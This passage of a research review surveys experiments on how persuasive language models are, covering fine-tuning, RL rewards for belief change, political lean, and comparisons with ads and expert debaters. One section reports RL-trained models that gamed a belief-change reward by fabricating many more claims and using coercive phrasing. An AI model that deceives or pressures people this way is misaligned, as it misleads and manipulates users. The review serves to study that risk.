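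Participants read short texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The models tailored their texts to each reader's age, politics and values. The table shows the average change in agreement on the study's scale.

| Text from | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same, then persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| The same, then IPO | 0.185 |
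| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, persuasive fine-tuning clearly helped, and IPO added no significant gain. But Hackenburg and colleagues had found no gain from imitation and a clear gain from a learned reward. Hackenburg's models could already argue competently before training, so they may have had less to learn from examples. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their IPO pairs from the same collection of arguments as their fine-tuning data, and the model learned from these fixed pairs without writing new answers. Models trained this way with DPO do considerably worse at chat than models trained with DPO on fresh answers.

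With about 175 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from IPO. Its figures are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain about three-quarters the size of the gain from persuasive fine-tuning. It is also odd that GPT-4, which was told to persuade, did no better than a neutral text, because other studies have found sizeable effects from models of that generation.

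### Reinforcement learning with belief change as the reward

Researchers have used PPO to train models to persuade, though with other models as the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 debate topics. In each episode, it argued for a claim to a larger Llama model, which chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. The reward was how far this listener moved towards support. The table shows the average movement, in steps on that scale, after three rounds of argument. Training used only the Llama listener.

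| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Both algorithms made the model more persuasive, and neither had a consistent advantage. The gains carried over to listeners not used in training, so the model had learned more than the weaknesses of one listener. But the choice of listener made a much larger difference than the training did. Before training, the same model moved the Mistral listener more than six times as far as the Llama listener. The 45 people who checked a sample of conversations for Cheng and You mostly found the Llama listener's changes of mind reasonable, but this doesn't show that the arguments would move people by similar amounts.

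Training of this kind can also lead to much more fabrication than Hackenburg and colleagues saw. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for changing a simulated listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the larger model's effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On one set of test cases, the models went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six within 100 training steps. They also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

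The amount of optimisation probably explains part of the contrast. Picking the best of 12 replies corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.6 per reply and doesn't change the model that writes them, whereas reinforcement learning updates the model, so it can build on each fabrication that succeeds. The simulated listeners may also have been easier to fool than people. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of selecting among ordinary replies, but become a tactic when a model is trained for long enough on belief change alone.

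### Telling a model to argue a side

All the models in Hackenburg's experiments had instructions to persuade, but most people don't set up their chatbot to argue with them. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested how much difference such instructions make.

The first test compared the political positions expressed by the base and chat versions of three models, using questions from a large American survey. The base versions mostly gave answers near the political centre, while the chat versions answered much like people who call themselves strong Democrats. Post-training had given the models a political lean, or at least strengthened it. The comparison cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF, because the chat versions had been through both.

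The team then tested whether such leanings influence users. They had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, often after a three-minute conversation with a model. The models were among the most liberal or most conservative on the topic. The team told some to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

Models that were not told to argue a side had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Telling models to argue a side added 10.6 points. A lean acquired in training therefore did little by itself, at least in a single short conversation. One reason may be that models rarely push a position unless told to. When the team put real users' political questions to several models, judges rated 64%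 to 81% of each model's answers as neutral.

### Campaign advertisements and newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real political advertising. In August 2025 they assigned Americans to a conversation with one of four chatbots, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated control. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6% of people to their side. A technical fault had blanked the minimum wage video, so the team used an earlier experiment's estimate of its effect, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the samples.

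These figures are shares of people who ended up on the persuader's side, so they cannot be compared with Hackenburg's average shifts. The comparison with advertising also favours the chatbots because a typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, while a speaker in a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. For a campaign, the practical question may be how many voters would spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot.

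Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues and repeated the test with newer models in November 2025. The table gives each model's effect, in percentage points, when instructed simply to persuade and when instructed to use information.

| Model | Plain | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
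| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information instruction made no difference on average. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive in both experiments, but the gains in August were smaller than the margin of error. The loss for OpenAI's models is better supported because it was larger and occurred in both experiments. Models given the instruction cited more sources and numbers, so GPT-5 became less persuasive while offering more evidence.

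The team also had a model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with larger shifts, and rebutting the user with smaller ones. These associations can mislead, because a chatbot is more likely to propose action to someone who is already being persuaded and to rebut someone who is resisting. The team assigned the information instruction at random, so the result for that instruction is stronger evidence. It means the link between claims and persuasion in Hackenburg's data does not hold for every model.

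### The same model with shorter messages

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the amount of text more directly. Its experiments compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, all arguing by text message. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

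The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. For the next experiment, the team limited the models to about 51 words per message and made them wait as long as a debater would. The team also gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

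The models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points at their usual speed and length, and the difference fell to zero when both were limited. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would have added only about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

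The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It does show that fluent, well-organised writing was not enough to make the models more persuasive than skilled people when both wrote equally short messages. The restricted models were still about as persuasive as coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. The result suggests that RLHF could increase persuasion by making answers longer, as preference training often does. But the team controlled length with instructions, and nobody has tested whether the extra length from preference training has the same effect.

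Readers' trust in the source also matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked to 2,144 Americans about a mistaken economic belief each held. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced the correction by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so it did not depend entirely on people seeing the model as neutral.

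### Written messages and lasting effects

Much AI-written text reaches people as a post, email or article that they cannot answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether AI conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message. The conversations were more persuasive by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the written messages moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversations.

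That gap may overstate the value of interaction, because a conversation of several turns also lets the model write far more than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

Model size also appears to matter less for a single text than for a conversation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared open models of widely different sizes, all given the same fine-tuning, and found that each increase in size brought a smaller gain in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such levelling off in conversations. A longer exchange may give a larger model more opportunity to use its knowledge.

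One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in a follow-up still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. The follow-up covered only conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues measured opinions immediately after people read the texts, and Chen and colleagues measured them immediately after the conversations. It is therefore unknown how long the effect of a written message lasts, or whether training a model to persuade makes its effect last longer.
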